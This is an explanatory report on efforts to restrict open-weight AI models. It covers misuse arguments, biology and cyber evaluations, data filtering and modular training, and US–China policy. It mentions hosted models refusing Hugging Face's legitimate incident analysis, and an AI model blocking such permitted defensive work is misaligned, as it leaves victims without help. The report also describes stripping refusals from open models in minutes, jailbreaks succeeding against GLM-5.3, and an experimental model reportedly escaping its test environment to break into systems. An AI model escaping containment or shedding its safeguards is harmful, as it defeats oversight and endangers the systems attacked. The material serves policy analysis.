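# Restricting open-weight AI models: who wants it, why, and what it achieves

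## What open weights are and where a restriction can act

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its trained parameters, called weights, so that anyone can download, run and change it. A closed model stays on servers its developer controls, and customers reach it through an app or a programming interface. ChatGPT and Claude run on closed models, while Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen are open-weight families. Since 2023, governments, some AI developers and some safety researchers have tried to limit the publication or use of open-weight models. Some of them fear what criminals or hostile states could do with a capable model that nobody can switch off. Others worry about dependence on foreign technology, or have closed models to sell. The dispute intensified in 2026, when the United States considered banning Chinese open models and China proposed export controls on them.

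A language model's weights are a very large set of numbers, fixed once training ends. The model converts text into numbers, multiplies these by the weights, layer after layer, and produces a probability for each possible next fragment of a word. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them in small steps until the probabilities fit the text that actually follows. Later rounds of training turn the model into an assistant and teach it to refuse certain requests. Almost everything the developer paid for ends up in the weights, which is why *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for a Brussels think tank, treats access to them as the main issue for governance, ahead of access to code or data.

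In practice θ is a set of files. Muse Spark Open, which Meta published in October 2026, has 816 billion weights. At one byte per weight, the model takes up about 816 gigabytes, and two Apple desktop computers with the largest memory option can together hold it, according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026). The model uses only 42 billion of its weights at a time, which reduces computation but not storage. Other open-weight models are small enough to fit on a phone.

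### Open-weight, closed and open-source

A government can restrict a closed model through the company that stands between the model and its users, but published weights have no such company. In June 2026, for example, the Trump administration ordered the AI company Anthropic to block non-Americans from its closed models Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic took both offline altogether because screening its users was difficult, as the newspaper Dawn reported. Soon afterwards OpenAI agreed to let the government approve every customer for its GPT-5.6.

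Many people call open-weight models "open-source", which overstates what the developers release. Open-source software comes with its source code and with permission to use, change and redistribute it for any purpose. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, has extended it to AI and also asks for information about the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found that none included this information. A Swiss public consortium has released a fully open model, with its weights, data and training code, but such models are rare. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cautions that public availability does not necessarily mean meaningful openness. Someone who has only the weights can use and alter a model but cannot rebuild it or check what it was trained on.

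Most weights also come with a licence, and the terms vary. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study of Chinese open models, describes a move towards permissive terms. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, limited redistribution and large-scale commercial use, but its R1, released a month later, used the standard MIT licence, which allows nearly everything. Some of the large releases of late 2026 have brought back some restrictions. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, a model index, reports that the Chinese company Z.ai published GLM-5.3 under its own licence. The Beijing company Moonshot AI did the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anyone may use, modify and redistribute that model, but Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* lists two conditions. A company that sells access to the model and takes in more than $20 million a year needs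 a separate agreement with Moonshot, and products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the model's name.

These conditions target large businesses, which is probably sensible because a licence is only as effective as the developer's ability to sue. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military users adopted Meta's models even though Meta's licence forbade it.

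### Why nobody can take a release back

Anyone who has the weights can run the model offline, train it further on new examples (fine-tuning) and share the original or the altered version. Each of these makes a release harder to recall. The developer can delete the files from its own page, but every existing copy still works, because running it takes only the files, standard software and a computer. Altered versions add to the number of copies. Developers have built more than 170,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen alone, according to a report by the model repository Hugging Face, summarised in 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026).

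The developer also cannot monitor people who run downloaded weights or cut off their access, because their requests never reach it. The operator of a closed model can log requests, look for signs of abuse and suspend accounts. The refusals trained into a model are part of the weights too, so anyone who has the weights can train them out. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while adapting it for a harmless purpose.

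Even a rough count of use is hard to get. Meinhardt and colleagues note that no central source has complete information. The partial measures also give conflicting results. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, Chinese laboratories accounted for 75% of the text processed over two weeks in late 2026 and American ones for 17%, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia expands lineup* (2026). The same article cites an analysis of visits to American and Chinese AI websites, in which American models had more than 90% of the traffic in August 2025. The two figures cover different dates and different kinds of user, and neither includes copies that companies run on their own servers.

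Models that are already released cannot be recalled, but a government can still influence the next release, and older copies become less important as better models appear. The effect of a restriction therefore depends partly on how far open models lag behind closed ones. The Hugging Face report estimates this lag at two to five months on some benchmarks.

### From training to the individual user

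If nobody can withdraw a published model, a regulator has to find the stages at which an identifiable person or company still has control. The five stages are training, publication, hosting, business use and individual use.

Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, takes large numbers of specialised chips, so a government can regulate the developer, the chip supplier or the data centre. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted foreign developers through export controls on the most powerful training chips and the equipment for making them. Chinese developers responded in part with designs that need less computation, as Meinhardt and colleagues describe. Rules on training also do not cover anyone who adapts somebody else's weights, which avoids the expense of training a model from scratch. Most of the US open models above 100 billion parameters released in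 the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones, according to a Hugging Face survey reported in 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026).

When a model is published, a government can regulate the developer and the repository that hosts the files. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) reports that one repository, Hugging Face, hosts more than 3 million models and that the American chipmaker Nvidia paid nearly $13 billion for it in September 2026. Washington could give orders to Hugging Face as easily as to Meta. It has no such power over Moonshot, which could put its files on a server elsewhere, and anyone who already has a copy can post it again.

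People can use an open-weight model without downloading it, by renting access from a hosting company. Among Hugging Face downloads where the model's size is known, 83% are of models below 1 billion parameters and 1% are of models above 100 billion. The 1% doesn't show how many people use the large models, because one download by a hosting company can serve many customers, but it is consistent with the view that most of their users rent access. At least seven companies, including Together AI, Groq and Fireworks AI, offered Muse Spark Open through an API at its launch. A restriction can act on such companies because they have customers, contracts and bank accounts, and can refuse service. They partly choose how much they know about their customers' requests. Amazon promises that its hosting service will store neither prompts nor outputs for its new model Ergo, so a legal duty to keep records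 would conflict with a selling point. National rules don't reach foreign hosting companies or people who run the model on their own hardware.

Businesses that build a model into their work or products are also easy to find. A government can set conditions on its own purchases, and banks and hospitals already have regulators who could ask which models they use. But a firm may not know whose weights its software runs on if its supplier rents a fine-tuned model from someone else. Moonshot's naming requirement would help only with very large products.

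Individual use is very hard to restrict. A state can punish someone for fraud or for breaking into a computer, whatever tools they used, and it could in principle make possessing certain weights an offence. But a model running on a home computer sends no signal to anyone, so enforcement would mostly begin after some harm had come to light.

### Four kinds of restriction

A *ban on publication* forbids developers to release weights or repositories to host them. It applies before the first download, when a rule can still prevent copies from existing. It binds only those within the jurisdiction of the state that passes it, so a national ban stops domestic publishers but leaves foreign models available.

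A *country-of-origin restriction* applies to a model because of where it was developed, regardless of what it can do. A government usually cannot stop a foreign developer from publishing a model, so it has to restrict hosting providers and buyers at home. It also has to decide what counts as foreign. For example, if an American company fine-tunes a Chinese model and sells it under a new name, the product is American but most of the training happened in China. Many large American releases fit this description, so the definition would determine much of the rule's effect.

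A *capability-based restriction* depends on what a model can do, or on how much computation went into its training, which laws count in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). It can treat Meta and Moonshot alike, but someone has to measure the capability, and the measurement describes only one version of a model that holders are free to change. Moonshot, for example, removed cybersecurity data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company reports that the published model solves 81% of the problems in a hard security test, against 90.5% for a version without this precaution. Testing the published model would give the lower score, so a tester would also have to fine-tune it to learn what a determined holder could make it do.

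*Duties on hosting providers or buyers* do not restrict publication. They might require a hosting provider to check its customers' identity, or a government agency to document which models it uses. These rules are the easiest to enforce because they apply to organisations that are easy to locate, but they do not affect people who run the weights themselves.

A single law can combine several of these. For example, a rule that forbids federal agencies from buying Chinese models imposes a duty on buyers and applies a country-of-origin test.

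### Who publishes capable weights in late 2026

Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open models. Moonshot put the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, on Hugging Face in early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in September, and Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B in August. DeepSeek's models became the most requested on OpenRouter that month, by Mozilla's count. The phone maker Xiaomi and the start-up MiniMax have also released large open models in 2026. In Europe the main publisher is the French company Mistral, whose Mistral Large 4 is among the open models in a comparison Amazon (2026) published on 1 December.

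The American list has changed quickly. When Dawn covered the June order, it described Meta as having stepped back from open models. By 10 August Meta had announced the open-weight Muse Glimmer (Sunil, 2026, *Meta to release new AI model's weights*), and the larger Muse Spark Open followed on 15 October (CNA, *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*). Amazon announced Ergo, its first open-weight model, on 1 December. It has 1.1 trillion parameters, and its licence allows commercial use and redistribution subject to a use policy (Business Standard, *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*). Nvidia publishes the Nemotron family and plans to expand it. Thinking Machines Lab, an American start-up, publishes a family called Inkling.

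Anthropic does not publish the weights of any Claude model. OpenAI and Google keep their flagship models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini, closed, but both have released smaller models with open weights, including Google's Gemma models. A company can therefore favour open weights for one product and oppose them for another. In December 2025, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was the highest-ranked American open model on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, although 22 Chinese releases ranked above it.

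The table gives some dates for orientation. The date for Llama's launch, in the first line, comes from PYMNTS's *Meta Adds 'Multimodal' Models to Its Llama AI Stable* (2025).

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Meta launches Llama, at first for approved researchers; the weights leak online in March | PYMNTS, for the launch |
| 2023 | President Biden's Executive Order 14110 sets reporting requirements for developers of advanced models; President Trump rescinds it in January 2025 | Özcan and colleagues |
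| January 2025 | DeepSeek publishes the weights of R1 | Meinhardt and colleagues |
| July 2025 | The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, open and closed, reaches its final version | Özcan and colleagues |
| June 2026 | A US order leads Anthropic to take two closed models offline | Dawn |
| July 2026 | Moonshot releases Kimi K3 | 凤凰网 |
| Summer 2026 | Washington debates a ban and declines it | Mozilla |
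| August and October 2026 | Meta releases Muse Glimmer, then Muse Spark Open | CNA |
| November 2026 | Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro | TechNode |
| December 2026 | Amazon publishes Ergo, its first open-weight model | Amazon |

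## The misuse argument and the evidence for it

Safety researchers who want limits on open weights worry mainly about misuse. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, made an early version of the case, which covered disinformation, targeted email scams and attacks on critical infrastructure. The argument now concentrates on biological and cyber attacks, because a few people could do great damage with either. It has four premises:

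- A sufficiently capable model can help someone carry out a biological or cyber attack.
- Anyone who holds the weights can remove the model's safeguards.
- The developer cannot monitor what people do with downloaded weights.
- Nobody can undo the release if the model turns out to be dangerous.

Özcan and colleagues conclude that developers should publish an advanced model only when credible evidence shows that its risks are manageable. In an opinion piece, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, they suggest reserving some weights for verified users with approved purposes. They accepted in 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of an open model, but this didn't reassure them, because a developer might publish a model before discovering that it had crossed a dangerous threshold.

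There is strong evidence that safeguards are easy to remove, and hardly anyone disputes that a release is permanent. The claim about monitoring is true of people who run a model on their own machines but only partly true of those who rent access. The claim that models help attackers has the weakest support, especially in biology, where the largest experiment found little effect with models from 2025. The argument also assumes that an open model gives attackers something they could not get from a closed model, a search engine or ordinary software, though its supporters often don't state this.

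### How easily safeguards come off

In May 2026 the Financial Times and Alice, an AI safety group, reported tests of altered open models from Meta and Google. According to the article, carried by The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), the journalists removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes. They used publicly available software and no specialist hardware, so the cost was presumably very low. The altered model answered questions about toxins that the original had refused, and an altered version of Google's Gemma 3 wrote code for stealing credit card details.

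The software's creator told the newspaper that people had made more than 3,500 altered models with it since its release in 2025, and that these had been downloaded 13 million times. He also said he had removed the safeguards from Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its launch. These are his own figures, and many of the downloads must have come from people who were curious or simply dislike refusals. The tests measured only whether the models would answer, not whether the answers would help anyone carry out an attack, which is much harder to test.

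Google didn't dispute the basic finding. It called the problem a known challenge for all open models and said that it evaluates its own before launch. OpenAI had found something similar before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained a version of gpt-oss to comply with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, while its scores on general benchmarks stayed about the same. Outsiders soon did the same, and Özcan and colleagues count hundreds of altered versions published after the launch.

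Skilled users also get past the safeguards of closed models, usually by wording a request so that the model doesn't refuse it. The provider can then fix the weakness for everyone. Someone who removes the safeguards from an open model has to succeed only once, and can then share the altered model with people who have no technical skill.

### Taking the knowledge out of the model

Training a model to refuse requests changes its responses but leaves most of its knowledge intact, so a little more training can undo the refusals. Some researchers therefore try to prevent models from learning dangerous material in the first place. If this works, an attacker would gain much less by removing the refusals.

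O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested the idea for biology. They trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, one on ordinary text and others on the same text without documents about dangerous biology. The strictest filter removed every document flagged by a keyword list, about 8% of the main training text. A milder filter used a small classifier to keep some harmless flagged documents in the last stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

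The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing subject, as an attacker would. Safeguards added after the main training usually fail within a few hundred steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (fragments of words) of biology text, more than ten times as much as the best alternative they tested.

O'Brien and colleagues don't think this is enough on its own. Anyone able to run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can run several thousand more at little extra cost. They expect the shortage of good training material to be a greater obstacle, since the public dataset they used and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make. An attacker can also supply the missing knowledge directly. The filtered models could answer questions using a relevant scientific abstract when the researchers gave them one.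 An additional safeguard blocked this, but no defence they tried withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together. They argue that someone who can find a document can read it without a model. That seems right for a trained biologist, but less so for a novice who needs the paper explained.

*Deep Ignorance* also used small models and measured dangerous knowledge with multiple-choice questions on harmless stand-in topics. Results from a larger model, gpt-oss, are less encouraging. OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of its training text and roughly halved the share of several other biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose training didn't include that reduction, and the two did about equally well on biology tests. This suggests that light filtering achieves little, but it doesn't contradict *Deep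 Ignorance*, because halving some datasets is a much milder step than removing a subject.

Filtering can also hurt legitimate users, because a vaccine laboratory may need the knowledge that the developer removed. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that the company AE Studio developed with Anthropic and that could avoid this problem. The method adds a small group of extra artificial neurons to every layer of the model for each sensitive subject. When the training text is about virology, the model uses both its general weights and its virology group to predict the next word, but the training process mostly or entirely freezes the general weights, so what the model learns about virology collects in the virology group. Deleting that group after training removes most of the knowledge. A developer could in principle publish the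 reduced model and keep the complete one for vetted users.

An 800-million-weight model was trained with separate groups of weights for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Deleting a group worked nearly as well as filtering the material out of the training data, and it withstood malicious fine-tuning about as well. The same fine-tuning restored almost all the knowledge after a method meant to erase it from a finished model. When half the training text had no subject label, as real text often doesn't, the modular method isolated the knowledge better than filtering.

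The largest model in these experiments has 5 billion weights, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has 560 times as many. Removal worked better in larger models, relative to unrestricted models of the same size, but the larger models still knew more about the removed subjects than the smaller ones did. The researchers measured how well the models predicted text, which is only a rough guide to what a model could help someone do. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company has not used the method in any Claude model and warns that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge to separate.

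Cybersecurity is probably one of these, because attacking software takes many of the same skills as writing it. Consistent with this, Kimi K3.1 Pro still did well on a hard security test after Moonshot left cybersecurity data out of its training. The approach looks more promising for biology, since biology depends on specific facts that appear in a small share of documents. But neither method affects the capable models that people have already downloaded.

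### Monitoring and recall

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that a hosting service knows which models its customers use, so it could watch for misuse on the developer's behalf. This would catch careless attackers, but a well-prepared group would avoid this monitoring by running the weights on its own computers or on general-purpose machines rented from a cloud company.

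Kapoor and colleagues also warn against assuming that monitoring closed models works. Someone who asks a model to find flaws in a program may own the program or plan to break into it, and the request can be identical in both cases. The proper comparison is therefore between open models with no monitoring and closed models with imperfect monitoring.

There is little dispute that developers cannot recall released weights. Even *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against restrictions from Microsoft and other companies, concedes that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that altered versions are hard to trace or reverse. A mistake about an open model is therefore more serious than the same mistake about a closed one. The developer's judgement that a model is safe to release has to remain correct for as long as people keep copies, even as attackers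 develop better tools to use with them. Defences may improve too, but the developer has to decide before knowing whether they will improve faster than the attackers' tools.

### The marginal-risk test

These three premises show that a developer loses control when it publishes weights. They don't show how much harm follows. Kapoor and colleagues proposed a test for this in 2024, which has since become the usual way to frame the dispute. It asks about *marginal risk*: how much risk an open model adds to what society already faces from closed models and existing technology. The test has six steps:

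1. Describe the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Establish how great the risk is without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

When they examined seven earlier studies of different kinds of misuse, they found six incomplete. They said this didn't make the studies wrong, only that none of the six had shown an additional risk from open models. The 25 authors include employees of Meta, Hugging Face and GitHub, which all have an interest in open models, but they still found a considerable marginal risk for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Open image models run on ordinary devices, users can fine-tune them to depict a particular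 person, and there were already victims.

The result depends heavily on the baseline. An open model gives attackers something new if the safeguards on equally capable closed models work, but adds much less if attackers can regularly get around them. OpenAI assumed they could when it assessed gpt-oss. Its baseline for biology was a version of its closed model o3 without refusals, meant to represent what a determined attacker could extract.

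Comparing each new open model only with those already available can also miss risk that builds up over many releases. If every model is only slightly better than the last, each one passes the comparison, yet after ten releases anyone can download a model that would have failed a comparison with the first. Wallace and colleagues raise this danger themselves and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk.

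Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not weigh the benefits of a release or cover dangers nobody has thought of. The test also depends on measurements that developers often don't make. In November 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* said that most evaluations still lacked a systematic comparison with existing tools and closed models. It added that such a comparison at release cannot settle how much harm a model might do after others have fine-tuned it, and recommended setting conditions in advance that would trigger a new evaluation.

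### A biological case: the novice in the laboratory

Researchers have mostly studied the threat of a person with little scientific training trying to make a known virus. Part of this risk exists without AI, because much of the relevant information is public. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies in which access to a language model gave no significant advantage over the internet in finding information for a biological attack. They also suspect that information is not the main obstacle. Existing defences include screening orders for synthetic DNA, which Özcan and colleagues want to tighten.

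Laboratory work depends on manual skill and on noticing when something has gone wrong, which written tests of a model don't capture. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested novices in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without language models. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, everyone worked alone on five tasks that together imitate the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

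The models ran without their usual classifiers, the separate programs that detect dangerous content. This makes the trial relevant to open weights even though the models were closed.

Only 4 of the 77 people with access to models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without access (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance. The group with models did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, a gap that fell just short of statistical significance. They also got further in 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

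Hong and colleagues then combined the data from all the tasks in an analysis they added after seeing the results. They estimated that access to models makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% credible interval, the range that contains the true value with 95% probability under their statistical model, runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with a slight disadvantage, no effect or more than a doubling.

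The trial is better evidence against a very large effect than against a moderate one, because so few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and the experts and forecasters they surveyed expected 12% and 27%.

There are other reasons not to apply the result to the models of late 2026. The models in the 2025 trial often gave participants wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and Hong and colleagues note that newer specialised systems make fewer such errors. Participants had four hours of training in how to use a model, and people are likely to get better at it. The Financial Times reported that open models have historically matched closed ones within six to twelve months. If that pattern held, the best open models caught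 up with the trial's models by the summer of 2026 and have since passed them. Hong and colleagues also say that their result may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. On the other hand, the trial supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to estimate the worst harm that someone could do by misusing it. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of several million dollars, but not enough to build such a model from scratch. They removed the model's refusals, then trained it on specialised biology material and on searching the web. The modified model scored below the closed model o3 on all but one of their own biology tests, and it did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It was generally the strongest of the open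 models they tested. On tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it scored three to five points above DeepSeek's R1 with web access.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal advisory group concluded that even the altered model fell short of "High" capability, which OpenAI defines in biology as giving novices meaningful extra help in creating known threats. The company also found that on most tests another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level, and it published the gpt-oss weights.

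OpenAI's test was more demanding than checking whether the released version refuses harmful requests, and it probably overstated what gpt-oss added, because OpenAI didn't give competing models the same dangerous training. But most of the test questions were harmless substitutes for real attack planning, and the training material was limited. OpenAI also judged its own product against a threshold it had set itself. Özcan and colleagues object to this lack of outside oversight and point out that DeepSeek and Alibaba released comparable models within weeks without presenting a similar evaluation.

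### A cyber case: searching software for flaws

Kapoor and colleagues applied their test to the automated search for vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that allow a break-in. Attackers, who may be individuals, small groups or states, need only one usable flaw, so defenders have to worry about all of them. But attackers had automated tools long before language models, and defenders use the same tools to find and repair flaws first. Companies also pay outsiders who report flaws, and they protect their systems in several layers so that one flaw is rarely enough. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully automated this search with open models, and they judged the marginal risk low.

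OpenAI's results from 2025 supported that judgement. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on 264 security puzzles from hacking competitions, then tested it on harder ones meant for professionals. The extra training made little difference. In simulated computer networks, where an attack takes many connected steps, every model they tested failed completely unless it received hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor use of time or giving up too early, rather than a lack of hacking knowledge. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts to solve a professional puzzle with 75% reliability. An attacker can make that many attempts on a copy of public code but would risk being noticed on a live system.

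Developers have been working to remove those general weaknesses, and the evidence on cyber attacks looked very different a year later. In April 2026 Anthropic said that its closed model Claude Mythos had found vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. In July an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, according to preliminary accounts that JP Schnapper-Casteras cites in a commentary for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. It is now hard to deny that a frontier model can help with a cyber attack.

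Both of these models were closed, however, and the incident at Hugging Face began inside a company that could in principle monitor its model and switch it off, so these cases provide little direct evidence about the marginal risk of open weights. That risk depends on how soon open models acquire the same skills (the UK AI Security Institute has compared open and closed models on cyber tasks) and on what defenders do in the meantime. Kapoor and colleagues had said that their low estimate held only if defenders kept better access to the best tools and used them, and if the balance between attack and defence did not shift sharply as models improved.

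### Whether openness favours attackers or defenders

The technology companies that signed the open letter of July 2026 think open weights help to keep that balance. They argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability to detect attacks and rehearse their response. They also argue that if many teams can examine and run a model, more of them will find and repair vulnerabilities. The signatories see a danger in relying on a few closed models, because outsiders cannot inspect them and many organisations would depend on each one.

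Hugging Face's response to the break-in supports the case for open weights. The company tried to use hosted AI models to work out what had happened on its systems, but they blocked the work. It turned to a Chinese open-weight model, which it ran on its own machines, as Schnapper-Casteras recounts. The hosted models had presumably reacted to material that looked like an attack. Kapoor and colleagues described this difficulty, in which the same request can come from an intruder or from the victim. A closed provider could reduce the problem by giving verified defenders fewer restrictions, but a company in an emergency may not have time to apply. The episode shows that open weights can be useful in defence, but a single case can't show that they help defenders more often than attackers.

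The signatories also rely on an analogy with open-source software, where public scrutiny has often improved security. The analogy only partly fits open models. When programmers fix a flaw in open-source software, most users want the new version because it protects them. A developer can also publish a safer version of a model, but an attacker has no reason to switch to it.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in a statement on the company's website. He agrees with the signatories that open weights widen access and strengthen competition, and says Anthropic has never advocated a ban. But he thinks broad access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. His main example is biology, where a sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while the defence would take years even in the best case. He refers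 to Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated the development of Covid-19 vaccines.

Some critics had accused Amodei's company, which sells closed models, of trying to protect its business, but his argument doesn't depend on his motives. He forecasts what models will be able to do and observes that vaccines reach people slowly. The observation is correct, and cyber defence is different because a company can often send a fix to millions of computers within days. The forecast is uncertain. The trial of novices offers little support for it, but Amodei is talking about more capable models than those the participants used.

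He wants to settle the question by testing all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. He cites the modular training research as one reason not to assume that open models will fail. Such tests could show whether a model helps a novice make a virus, but whoever decides whether to publish the model would still have to judge how quickly the rest of society could respond if the test proved wrong.

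## What security officials want to prevent

The misuse argument applies equally to models from Meta and Moonshot, but American security officials usually also care which country a model comes from and who uses it. They pursue three aims, often in the same report or speech, and each calls for a different restriction. Some want to keep adversaries from obtaining American capability, which means limiting what American developers publish. Others want to avoid dependence on models built under Beijing's laws, which means limiting Chinese models in the United States. Still others want to stop Chinese companies from training on the outputs of American models, which means penalising those companies whether or not they publish their weights.

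### Keeping American capability from adversaries

Members of Congress objected to open weights as early as June 2023, after the weights of Meta's Llama leaked. In a letter for the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, complained that anyone in the world could now use the model without oversight. They noted that ChatGPT refused to write a message in which someone pretends to be a son in need of money, while Llama wrote it. They asked Meta whether it had considered giving researchers access through an API instead, and whether it would withhold models above a certain size or capability from the public.

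The two senators were worried about criminals using the models for spam, fraud, malware and obscene material. They never mentioned China or any other foreign state. They also acknowledged that open models help researchers find flaws and keep a few companies from dominating the field. The worry about foreign armies rests on other evidence, such as allegations that Chinese military users adopted Llama. The most direct attempt to deny capability to foreigners, the June 2026 order that Anthropic block non-Americans from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, applied to closed models.

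Limiting American open models denies an adversary something only if they are better than what it already has. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US Commerce Department, concluded in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out in June 2026. If so, a ban on American open releases that month would have kept from China only models weaker than its own.

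A commercial test from November suggests that this also holds for some cyber tasks. The Israeli company A Security built practice websites with 14 hidden flaws each and measured how many each model could find and exploit. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run. GLM-5.3 found 86% per run and was the only model to find every flaw at least once across three runs. The five closed models came from Google, xAI and OpenAI, not Anthropic, and all the models ran inside A Security's own attack software, so the results aren't a general ranking.

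*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether models could exploit 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. The strongest closed models achieved the most serious outcome, running code of their own choosing, in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did. An American company that published a model of that strength in July 2026 would therefore have given foreign attackers something new. The case for denying them access is strongest for models near the frontier and weak for most of the open models that American companies release.

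American limits also leave attackers free to use Chinese releases. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude with its safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but they also cite CAISI's separate finding that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model at the time.

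### Avoiding dependence on Chinese models

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese models. The report mainly compares these models to Huawei's network equipment. In 2012 another House committee warned that the equipment was dangerous, but carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The committees think models will be harder to find than the Huawei equipment, because companies adapt and rename models and build them into other products without disclosing their origin.

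There is good evidence that Americans use these models widely. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that 60% of the American text sent through OpenRouter in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models cost up to 30 times as much per token. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its own model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Airbnb told the committees that closed models gave it less flexibility.

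The committees also argue that Beijing wants this dependence. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy have described a strategy of cheap exports that tie users to Chinese technology. Some newer licences have stricter terms, which suggests to the committees that Chinese companies are starting to profit from this dependence.

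The Huawei comparison is persuasive about how hard these models are to trace, but less so about control. A downloaded copy of Kimi would keep working if Moonshot closed tomorrow or Beijing forbade further exports. An American company would lose access to the next version, and if it had fine-tuned Kimi, it would have to repeat that work on another model. The committees say that replacing a model can take months. That would be a real burden, but the company could keep using the old model in the meantime.

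Some of the committees' evidence concerns a different danger, the misuse of a published model. They cite break-ins at South Korean banks in autumn 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. A rule that stopped American companies from using DeepSeek would not have prevented those break-ins.

Beijing's laws affect what outsiders can learn about Chinese models. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* describes how Z.ai published a list of software vulnerabilities found by GLM-5.3, then removed it and said it would report future findings through state databases. China also requires companies to report serious cyber incidents to the authorities, though not to the public. American federal law doesn't require public disclosure either, but OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed several incidents voluntarily. Colville found nothing comparable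 in the Chinese laboratories' technical papers, which may mean that they had no such incidents or that they did not disclose them.

### What CAISI found in Chinese models

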